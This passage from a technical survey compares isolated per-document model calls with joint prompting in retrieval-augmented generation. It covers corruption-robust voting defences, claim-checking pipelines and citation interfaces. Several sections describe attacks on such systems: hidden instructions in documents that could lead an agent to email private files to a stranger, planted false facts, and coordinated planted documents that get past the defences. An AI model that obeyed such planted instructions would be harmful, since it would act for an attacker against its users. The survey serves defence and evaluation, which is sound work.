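The right answer wins the vote if its lead among the uncorrupted passages is larger than the number of corrupted ones, whatever the corrupted ones contain. Someone who can alter existing passages can do more damage, because each alteration can move a vote from the right answer to the runner-up. The right answer's lead among the original ten passages must then be more than twice the number of altered passages.

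Certified accuracy is the share of test questions for which the right answer is safe in this sense. For keyword counting, Xiang and colleagues find every set of keywords that could survive, generate an answer from each, and count the question only if all the answers are correct. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the model, the question and the defence. However, the calculation requires the correct answer and a set of honest passages, so it can rate a system on a test set but can't guarantee a particular answer to a user.

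Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, with one corrupted passage in ten. These are the results for Mistral 7B with keyword counting:

| | Joint prompting | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean data | 69% | 71% |
| Certified accuracy | None | 38% |
| Accuracy with a hidden instruction in one passage | 5% | 72% |
| Accuracy with false facts in one passage | 16% | 72% |

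Across the tests, the share of questions on which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer fell from over 90% in the worst cases to about 10%. The certified 38% is the minimum accuracy under any attack, while the 72% was measured under two particular attacks, so accuracy under the worst attack probably lies between them. Certified accuracy was 71% on multiple-choice questions, where the program can simply count votes.

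These are 2024 results from samples of 100 questions, and the models (Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5) are very old. The arithmetic of the vote also applies to newer models, but the percentages don't. Keyword counting suits only short answers. When Mistral wrote biographies, it scored 64.8 out of 100 with keyword counting, compared with 78.4 with joint prompting.

### Later defences

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the separate answers only to decide which documents to trust. A natural language inference model compares every pair of answers, and the program finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it takes the one with the higher-ranked documents, since a planted page has more trouble reaching the top of a search. The model then answers from the chosen documents in an ordinary joint prompt.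 With GPT-4o mini and ten documents, one of which contained a hidden instruction in the attacked conditions, the scores were:

| | Joint prompting | RobustRAG | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, clean | 77 | 71 | 76 |
| RealtimeQA, first document corrupted | 49 | 68 | 70 |
| Biographies, clean | 81.0 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| Biographies, tenth document corrupted | 9.8 | 61.4 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG avoids RobustRAG's losses on long texts because the last call contains whole documents. But this also means the model again has to write the citations itself.

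*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) selects among retrieved texts without separate calls to the model. From eight texts, it forms all 56 possible groups of three and turns each group into a vector. It then finds the smallest ball centred on one of these vectors that contains more than half of them, and selects the group at the centre. Groups without corrupted texts should resemble one another, so the central group should be one of them. The model receives a weighted average of the vectors of the three selected texts.

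The guarantee requires more than half of the groups to be free of corrupted texts. With one corrupted text, 35 of the 56 groups are clean, but with two, only 20 are. At this size, the guarantee covers only one corrupted text. It limits how far the selected vector can move but doesn't ensure a correct answer.

Tan and colleagues compared PRA-RAG with RobustRAG on Natural Questions, where most questions need only one passage, and on HotpotQA, which has multi-hop questions. In the attacked conditions, about 20% of the texts were corrupted. "Attacker's answer" is the share of questions on which the attack succeeded.

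| Model and method | Natural Questions: clean | Attacked | Attacker's answer | HotpotQA: clean | Attacked | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, joint prompting | 61% | 26% | 46% | 55% | 17% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B, RobustRAG | 67% | 66% | 9% | 57% | 56% | 24% |
| Mistral 7B, PRA-RAG | 60% | 62% | 1% | 49% | 37% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B, joint prompting | 67% | 31% | 45% | 55% | 23% | 43% |
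| Vicuna 7B, RobustRAG | 48% | 40% | 8% | 44% | 31% | 10% |
| Vicuna 7B, PRA-RAG | 53% | 49% | 1% | 50% | 49% | 0% |

PRA-RAG almost eliminated the attacker's answers, but it didn't always replace them with correct ones. With Mistral, RobustRAG was more accurate than PRA-RAG under attack on both sets. PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 26 or 27 for RobustRAG. Attacks on PRA-RAG succeeded at most 9% of the time with any of the six models tested, including GPT-5 mini.

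Cordon-MAS is stricter. One model turns each document into short structured claims, a second stage compares the claims across documents, and the model that writes the answer receives only the approved claims. Across five sets of questions, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time, compared with 14.3% for RobustRAG and 27.5% for joint prompting. But on clean data, Cordon-MAS declined to answer 40% of questions and answered about 49% correctly, compared with 53% for joint prompting. Its low attack success rate is uncertain because each set had only 50 questions. On one set, the rate was 2.0% in one sample and 26.5% in another.

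Newer attacks get past the older defence more often. According to *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), one recent attack succeeded 20% to 43% of the time against a defence modelled on RobustRAG.

### Multi-hop questions under a vote

In tests by Tan and colleagues on untampered documents, reading one passage per call did not lower Mistral's score on HotpotQA, even though the benchmark's questions are designed to require facts from more than one passage. Vicuna lost 11 points on HotpotQA but 19 on Natural Questions, so missing links between passages are probably not the main reason for its drop. HotpotQA draws on Wikipedia, and the models may have supplied the missing facts from memory.

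Other tests did find a loss. *InceptionRAG* (2026) reports a marked drop in accuracy on clean HotpotQA questions when each document had its own call and a majority vote decided the answer. Cordon-MAS answered only 40% of the clean HotpotQA questions, against 50% to 79% on the other four sets, which Yu and colleagues blame on reading the documents separately. ReliabilityRAG could have the same problem despite its final joint prompt, because in the tests it dropped every document whose call returned "I don't know", as the call for document [2] would in the coup question.

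Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting a multi-hop question into single steps and running RobustRAG on each. This amounts to follow-up rounds with a vote in every round, so each step would need a majority of uncorrupted passages.

### When the honest documents lose

All these defences rely on agreement, so they fail when too few documents contain the correct answer. According to Xiang and colleagues, useful passages must outnumber malicious ones. Uncorrupted but irrelevant passages don't help. If only two of ten passages contain the answer, two corrupted ones are enough for a tie.

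A true fact that appears in only one document looks much like a planted one. Cordon-MAS makes this explicit by giving each claim a risk score:

R = I × (1 − S)

I measures how much the answer changes when the claim is removed, and S is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. The system rejects any claim with R above 0.65. If a claim has an influence of 0.8 and half of the related claims agree with it, R is 0.4 and the claim passes. If none agree, R is 0.8 and the system rejects the claim, even if it is true. If nine articles name a company's former chief executive and a newer one names the current chief executive, any method that favours agreement will tend to pick the wrong person.

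Several planted documents can also defeat the check by supporting one another. In tests by Yu and colleagues, 63% of these attacks got through every stage of Cordon-MAS. A program should therefore at least give one vote to each website or author rather than to each passage. Otherwise, a long page that the search step has split into four passages gets four votes.

### Instructions hidden in documents

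Prompt injection is an attempt to control a model through instructions in the text it reads. It is most dangerous when the model can act, for example by sending email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a model may obey any instruction it reads. It therefore proposes that once a model has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action.

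The map-reduce pattern applies this rule to a collection of documents. Suppose an assistant must find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and can also send email, a single malicious file could make it send private files to a stranger. In the map-reduce version, a separate call with no access to tools reads each file and returns only "true" or "false". At most, a malicious file could be wrongly marked as an invoice, and its author could have achieved the same result by submitting a real invoice.

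Ordinary code can combine the results safely if no single document can distort its output much, as with a vote. A model with tools can also combine them safely if the program restricts what the document calls may return, for instance to a number. In the invoice example, the model that sends the email therefore must not read the files, and the program has to attach them itself.

Isolated calls that return a free-text answer and a quote don't meet this standard. Checking that the quote appears in the document doesn't help, because a hidden instruction copied word for word passes the check. In a safer design, the merge model receives only dates, numbers or choices from a fixed list, and code adds the quotes to the finished text.

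Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe another option, the dual LLM pattern, for text that a program can't reduce to such values. The program stores each reply under a name, and the model with tools uses the name without seeing the contents. It could write "The coup took place on DATE4", and the program would fill in the date. But the model can't compare findings it can't see, so this works better for forms and tables than for summaries. None of these restrictions stops a bad document from producing a false date in its own call, so the merge step still has to limit that document's influence.

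### Honest disagreement and MADAM-RAG

A vote also picks a single answer, even when more than one is right. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name, and a third falsely gives 1998. A good answer includes both true years and leaves out the false one. Isolated calls show that the documents differ, but a model that reads only one of them can't tell whether the others are newer, more reliable or about a different person.

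The MADAM-RAG system gives each document to a separate agent, which first answers without seeing the other documents. Another model, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its choice. Each agent then reads this explanation alongside its own document and may revise its answer. The debate ends when no agent changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three datasets. FaithEval has conflicting documents but one right answer per question, AmbigDocs has several right answers, and RAMDocs mixes several right answers with false and irrelevant documents. A response counted as correct only if it included every right answer and no false one.

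| Model and method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, joint prompting | 27.3% | 54.2% | 32.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MADAM-RAG | 43.1% | 58.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, joint prompting | 38.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MADAM-RAG | 57.7% | 52.7% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, joint prompting | 21.0% | 51.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, MADAM-RAG | 38.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% |

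MADAM-RAG did better in every comparison, though only slightly on RAMDocs, which is the closest of the three to a real search. With Llama on FaithEval, the extra rounds of debate added 5.3 of the 15.8 points gained, and the rest came from the separate answers and the aggregator. The debate makes the source labels less reliable, because from the second round on, each agent has read a summary of the others' answers and may repeat a fact from another agent's document.

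Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, rebuilt MADAM-RAG with GPT-5 mini and got much worse results. On 921 factual questions with no corrupted documents, the rebuilt system gave no answer 41.4% of the time and was 56.6% accurate, compared with about 92% for joint prompting. Korn's version showed agents one another's full replies instead of a summary, which may explain part of the failure. The questions also involved little real conflict for the agents to resolve through debate.

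Fixed rules can replace the debate, but they depend on accurate answers from each document. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) extracts an answer from each document, then groups the answers with code. It did better than joint prompting on documents written from templates, where even simple rules could extract every answer, but did worse when the wording was more natural.

### Which source is newer or better

A merge model that sees the sources' names may still choose badly between them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people and places, each with an invented source. Most models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, but repeating a less preferred source's claim could reverse the preference. Most models also rarely chose "Can't be answered", although they had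 no good way to decide. Code can reduce the effect of repetition by grouping identical findings before the merge model reads them.

Rating the documents' trustworthiness before rewriting an answer may add little. *ConflictScore* (2026) checks each claim against every document separately, which exposes conflicts but treats all documents as equally reliable. In a small trial where a model rated the documents first, the score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

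A document's publication date can mislead. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (2026) points out that a new page may describe an expired policy or an old version of a product. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) found that adding dates to documents did little to stop models from relying on outdated ones, but that adding an explicit period of validity helped large models. An isolated call can often extract that period from its document, and code can then discard facts that no longer apply. Reliability is harder to extract, because a document seldom contains good evidence of how reliable it is.

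## Reading documents together and checking claims separately

A system can also read the documents together and separate them only to check claims. The model first answers from a prompt containing all the documents and cites its sources, then separate calls compare each claim with the text it cites. The answer can combine facts from several documents, and a claim with the wrong citation should fail its check. However, the check only tests whether the cited text supports the claim, so it can miss cases where the model answered from memory instead of from the documents.

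### From draft to checked answer

The procedure looks like this:

```
draft = answer(question, all documents)        # joint prompt, with citations

for each claim in split(draft):
    text = the documents the claim cites, joined together
    if check(claim, text) is "supported":      # fresh call: claim and text only
        keep the claim
    else if adding another document to text makes it pass:
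        keep the claim and add the citation
    else if a weaker version of the claim passes:
        keep the weaker version
    else:
        drop the claim
```

Each claim must make sense on its own, as in Rashkin and colleagues' test of support. For example, "It took place on 28 March" has to become "The coup in Kinshasa took place on 28 March 2004" before the program sends it.

The program should fetch the cited text from its own records. If the model invents an identifier, as it did with "30-pl", the program finds no text and rejects the claim without another model call. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that works this way. Code compares exact claims, such as a savings goal of $20,000, with the stored value. Claims that need interpretation go to a model call that contains only the claim and the cited passage, so that the reasoning behind the draft can't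 bias the result.

The checking prompt needs a clear standard. The prompt in *VeriTrail* (2025) tells the model to accept a claim only if the excerpts strongly imply all of it, without outside information. For example, excerpts that report only that John worked on several team projects don't justify the claim that he "highlights the importance of collaboration in driving innovation". This standard should also catch the error that Hagar and colleagues' tools made when they reported the senator's opinion as fact. The program could repair that error by attributing the opinion to the senator.

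### A claim that needs two documents

Suppose the draft states that a coup took place in the capital of DR Congo on 28 March 2004, and correctly cites [2] and [4]. The result depends on what the program puts in the checking call:

| Text in the call | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|
| [2] alone | No, it names the capital but mentions no coup |
| [4] alone | No, it reports a coup in Kinshasa but doesn't identify the city as the capital |
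| [2] and [4] together | Yes |

A program that checks each citation separately would therefore drop a true claim with complete evidence. It has to join the cited documents first.

If the draft cites only [4], the claim should fail the check, but the program shouldn't drop it yet. It can repeat the check with each of the other documents added to [4]. With 20 documents, this takes at most 19 more calls, whereas testing every pair would take 190. The prompt in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) has the model check, in one call, whether any single document supports the claim and, if none does, whether several do together. That puts all the candidate documents back in one prompt, but the model has only one claim to check.

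Longer chains have the same problem. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The founder of Acme was born in France". One passage names Mira as the founder, another gives her birthplace as Alder, and a third places Alder in France. The passages support the claim only when all three are read together.

Claims about what a document leaves out are even harder to check. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GANDR*, a system for legal questions. A draft states that a contract does not address ownership of intellectual property and cites clause 9, which covers revenue sharing. The check correctly marks the claim as unsupported, but no single clause could support it, because the claim depends on every clause in the contract. The call that checks such a claim must therefore contain the whole contract.

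### Citing during or after writing

A system that checks claims after writing could also add the citations at that stage. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of adding citations on four sets of questions and claims, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. In one, the model wrote the answer and its citations in a single pass. In the other, a second pass added the citations to a finished draft.

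They recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes uses, mainly because it gave higher coverage, which they define as the share of the correct citations that appear in the response. Their overall averages combine quite different methods, however. The fairest comparison is between the two versions that used ordinary retrieval:

| Test set | Citation F1, during | Citation F1, after | Coverage, during | Coverage, after |
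|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (open questions) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| FEVER (claims to verify) | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Citing afterwards had higher coverage on all four sets but a better F1 score on only one. The coverage figures are also hard to interpret, because Saxena and colleagues define coverage almost exactly as they define recall, yet on ALCE citing afterwards had a coverage of 0.62 and a recall of only 0.28.

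Two library specialists also rated 100 responses for each method and test set. They found support for every claim in 78% of the responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of the others. They judged that 37% of the first group and 41% of the second contained invented citations. These figures again average over all the methods. Guan's test of CAMS, which kept the claims and documents the same, found slightly better precision when sources came before writing, so the order alone doesn't seem to matter much.

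### VeriCite: both designs in one system

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, combined a joint draft with isolated calls and checked the output of both. Each question came with five passages, and the system worked in three stages:

1. The model answers from all five passages, with citations. A natural language inference classifier compares each statement with its cited passages, joined together, and the program drops statements that fail.
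2. A separate call for each passage asks whether it is useful. If it is, the model answers the question from that passage alone. The classifier checks each sentence of this answer, and code adds the passage's number.
3. A last call merges all the surviving statements into one answer. Its prompt also contains the original passages, so that the model can work out what each statement refers to.

The coup claim could pass the first stage because the classifier reads [2] and [4] together. The second stage could produce the claim only if the model also drew on its memory.

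The researchers tested VeriCite with five open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are averages over the five:

| Test set | Correctness, joint prompt | Correctness, VeriCite | Citation F1, joint prompt | Citation F1, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (ambiguous questions) | 38.4 | 41.3 | 71.5 | 75.4 |
| ELI5 (explanations) | 13.6 | 11.8 | 39.4 | 52.3 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 46.4 | 46.5 | 41.3 | 52.8 |
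| MuSiQue (multi-hop) | 12.4 | 11.8 | 19.7 | 29.6 |

Citations improved on every dataset. Correctness rose on one, fell on another and barely changed on average on the two multi-hop datasets, though results there varied by model. On MuSiQue, Llama 3 8B's correctness fell from 12.2 to 8.4, while Qwen2.5 7B's rose from 12.6 to 14.8. The researchers suspect that judging passages one at a time works poorly when the answer depends on several of them.

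They also removed parts of the system, using Llama 3 8B on ASQA:

| Version | Correctness | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain joint prompt | 38.4 | 69.5 |
| Full VeriCite | 41.6 | 77.7 |
| Without the joint draft | 39.2 | 73.6 |
| Without the separate passage answers | 38.6 | 75.4 |
| Without the classifier's checks | 41.6 | 68.9 |

The joint draft and the separate answers each added correct material that the other lacked. But without the checks, citations were no better than with a plain joint prompt, even though code had labelled every statement from the separate calls. This is probably because the last call rewrites everything and can move or lose those labels.

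The versions with only one source of statements come closest to directly comparing isolated calls with joint prompting. The joint draft led to slightly better citations, and the separate answers to slightly better correctness. Both versions ended with a call containing all five passages, so neither kept the source guarantee of an isolated call.

VeriCite's citation scores may be inflated, since they come from the same kind of classifier that it uses to filter statements. However, a test with 200 questions suggests that most of the gain is real. Citation F1 was 79.2 when the large model DeepSeek-R1 checked the statements, compared with 80.1 when the classifier did. When Llama 3 8B checked its own statements, the score was only 73.0.

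### When a check is too strict

A check that rejects good claims can do more harm than the errors it removes. In GANDR, a drafter writes a legal answer from eight passages, and a critic audits each claim in a fresh call to the same model. The critic sees the question, the passages and the draft, but not the drafter's reasoning. On 148 claims that two annotators with legal training also judged, the critic found 88% of the poorly supported ones, but one in five of its warnings was wrong.

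GANDR therefore doesn't let the critic block an answer. It accepts any draft that has the required structure and cites passages from the search results, and it shows the critic's verdicts alongside the answer. Qian, Wang and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it reached the right conclusion and every citation led to a retrieved passage. By that measure, GANDR got 70.8% of 185 questions right. An earlier version, which required a draft to score at least 0.95 on the claim checks or be rewritten, got 48.1%. Nearly every draft failed, and the repeated rewrites made the answers worse. In an answer with fewer than 20 claims, a single failed claim puts the score below 0.95.

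Pavlíček and colleagues found similar damage from fixed rules in a fact-checking system with a 9-billion-parameter model. Under one rule, the model had to have individually marked at least one passage as supporting its verdict. If a verdict broke a rule, the program replaced it with "not enough information". In one test, the system failed to decide 34 claims that it should have decided, and 33 of them had complete evidence in the prompt. The model abstained on 15 of those 33, and the rules overturned its verdict on the other 18. On one of the three sets of claims, the rules reduced accuracy by six points.

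When a check fails, asking the model again is sometimes better than discarding its verdict. In one case, the model was checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. It correctly reasoned that the passage refuted the claim, but then wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The rule discarded the verdict because it didn't match the reasoning. A second call might have kept the correct reasoning and fixed the field.

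### What a citations interface guarantees

Some model providers build part of the checking into their interface. With Anthropic's citations feature, a developer supplies the documents separately from the question, and the system divides plain text and PDFs into sentences. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the model outputs its citations in a standard format, and the system turns them into a document number, a location and the cited text. The system copies that text from the document, so the model can't misquote it.

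In May 2026, Anthropic's *Citations* said that citations were "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents". The current version omits that sentence but describes the same mechanism. Anthropic's guide for developers also says that the feature won't return citations to documents or locations that the developer didn't provide.

A valid pointer can still lead to the wrong sentence. If the model answers the coup question and cites only the report in [4], the location is real and the quotation is exact, but the evidence is incomplete. The pointer also doesn't show that the model took the answer from that sentence. Some statements may have no citation. For data extraction, Anthropic tells developers to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, because the interface guarantees neither.

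The feature also lets developers give each document a title and a note about its context, which the model reads but can't cite. If a company's name appears only in the title, the model can answer a question about that company's revenue, but the cited sentence may read only "Revenue rose 12% this year". A separate check would then have to include the title, or it would reject a sound claim. The model also can't cite images in PDFs or scanned pages without extractable text.

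The citation interface works just as well with one document per call. The program already knows which document is being cited, and the interface supplies the exact sentence, so the program doesn't have to search for the quote. In a joint call, the model can cite several documents for one statement, such as [2] and [4]. In both cases, the claim still has to be checked against the cited text.

### Checking questions without the draft

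The idea of hiding a draft from the step that checks it is older than these systems. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues tested it in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023). A model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test the draft's facts, answers them without seeing the draft, and then revises it. For example, a model asked for politicians born in New York might list Hillary Clinton. When it then answers the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", it correctly says Chicago and removes her from the list.

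*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* tested Llama 65B without any documents and varied what the prompt contained when the model answered the checking questions. In the joint version, the draft, the questions and their answers shared one prompt. The two-step version put the questions in a new prompt without the draft, and the factored version gave each question its own prompt. A fourth version added a call for each question to compare its answer with the draft.

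| Version | Lists of people, precision | Harder lists, precision | Biographies, factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | Not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factored, with comparison | Not tested | Not tested | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helped on both kinds of list, but separating the questions from one another made little further difference. This fits Dhuliawala and colleagues' explanation that a model tends to repeat errors from its earlier text when that text is still in its context. The model was also more accurate on individual questions, answering about 70% correctly, than in its lists, where only about 17% of the names were correct.

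The wording of a question also mattered. On the harder lists, precision was 22% with open questions and 19% with yes/no questions. The researchers observed that a model tended to agree with whatever fact a yes/no question contained. A claim check is this kind of yes/no question, which is one reason to ask the checker to point to its evidence.

Some of the gain in precision came from shorter answers. In the two-step version, the average number of correct names per list fell from 0.59 to 0.38, while wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68. The model also relied on its memory both to answer and to check its answers, so it could confirm its own mistakes. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes adding retrieved documents to reduce this problem.

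### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, isolated the steps of a model's reasoning. To find out whether The Shins formed before Paramore, their system uses separate calls to ask when each band formed and a final call to compare 1996 with 2004. They wanted the written reasoning to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Faithfulness is similar to provenance, but it concerns reasoning steps instead of documents.

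The researchers tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. To measure faithfulness, they inserted a mistake into the model's reasoning and counted how often the final answer changed. A model that relies on its written reasoning should change its answer often. They also added a wrong suggestion from the user and measured how far accuracy fell.

| | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | Sub-questions in one context | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
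|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion, in points | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

Writing the reasoning as sub-questions accounted for most of the improvement on inserted mistakes, since the improvement was nearly as large when everything stayed in one context. The model resisted the wrong suggestion better only when the contexts were separate. The calls that answered the sub-questions never received the suggestion, so it could affect only the steps that included the original question.

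Using separate contexts also reduced accuracy by about four points. Radhakrishnan and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the rest of the conversation, then repeated them without getting an answer. A question like "When did the coup take place there?" is hard to answer in a new call, just as document [4] is hard to interpret without [2]. In both cases, separating the calls keeps out earlier errors but also leaves out a fact the model needs.

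### Tests on newer models

Recent studies use the same idea, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from isolation. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure they call a Tribunal. Two calls propose quotations for and against a claim, and code checks that the quotations are real. An auditor then judges each quotation without being told which side it was meant to support. They hid this because earlier research had found that a model's judgement drifts towards a score it has seen, even when instructed to ignore it. Code then works out the verdict, or abstains.

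They gave every method the same evidence for 300 claims and used Qwen 3.5 9B throughout:

| Method | Correct verdicts | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One call | 186 | 3,754 |
| Five calls and a majority vote | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal alone | 164 | 17,244 |
| One call, replaced by the Tribunal when it reaches a verdict | 195 | About 21,000 |

The Tribunal alone did worse than a single call because it abstained on 132 claims, and the single call had been right on 63 of those. Its verdicts were useful as corrections, but asking the same model five times worked equally well and used slightly fewer tokens. A larger auditor, or one from another developer, didn't make the Tribunal's verdicts more reliable. Between 77% and 81% of them were correct in every version.

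GANDR offers similar evidence from stronger models. With GPT-5.4, it scored 80.0% on the strict measure, compared with 76.8% for a single call with the same answer format. But 98.6% of the drafts in the main test passed on the first round, so the critic could change almost none of them. Qian, Wang and colleagues attribute GANDR's lead to the drafting prompt and the rule for accepting drafts.

Neither study measured the effect of isolation, which would require running the same checker with the hidden information restored. The 2023 experiments made that comparison, but only on models that are now very old. Newer models may be less likely to repeat their own errors, so isolation could help them less.

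### Choosing a route for each question

A system could also use a classifier, or the model itself, to send questions that short findings can answer to isolated calls and the rest to a joint prompt. No published study appears to have measured this kind of routing. BriefContext has a similar rule for when to split a prompt, but it depends on whether documents are in bad positions, not on whether the question needs several documents.

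A routing step can add model calls without improving accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues tested a gate in which the model judged whether the retrieved passages were sufficient, and the system searched again if they were not. When the evidence was easy to find, the gate more than doubled the number of calls and improved accuracy on none of the three sets of claims. For 273 of the 293 claims, the final prompt was identical with and without the gate. When the system had to search full document collections, the gate gained one to four points in one run.

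Mistakes by a router can be very unequal in cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of questions are decomposable. Isolated calls answer 90% of those correctly and joint prompting answers 85%. On the remaining questions, which need links between documents, isolated calls answer 40% correctly and joint prompting 80%. Using a joint prompt for everything gives 83.5%, and perfect routing gives 87%. If the router is wrong at the same rate e on both kinds of question, accuracy is:

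0.7 × (90 − 5e) + 0.3 × (80 − 40e) = 87 − 15.5e

With e above about 0.23, the router does worse than no router at all. A better one would treat the two mistakes differently. If isolation gains a points on a decomposable question and loses b points on one that needs links, the router should choose isolated calls only when the probability p that the question is decomposable satisfies:

p > b / (a + b)

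With a = 5 and b = 40, p must exceed 89%. The formula includes only accuracy, so a developer who needs reliable source labels could accept a lower threshold.

The router also has to estimate p before the model reads the documents, and the question alone may not provide enough information. "When did a coup take place in the capital of DR Congo?" looks like a multi-hop question, but one document answers it if [4] describes Kinshasa as the capital. A question about a company's revenue looks simple, but a later document may have corrected the figure.

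Trying the isolated calls first avoids some of this guesswork. If every call returns "not found in this document", the program sends all the documents to a joint prompt. In the earlier example with 20 long documents, running the isolated calls on a cheap model adds less than 2 cents to the 40-cent joint call. The program can also switch to a joint prompt when the findings disagree, as they would for the two coups in Ostrenia. It will still miss cases where one call guesses wrong and no other finding contradicts it.
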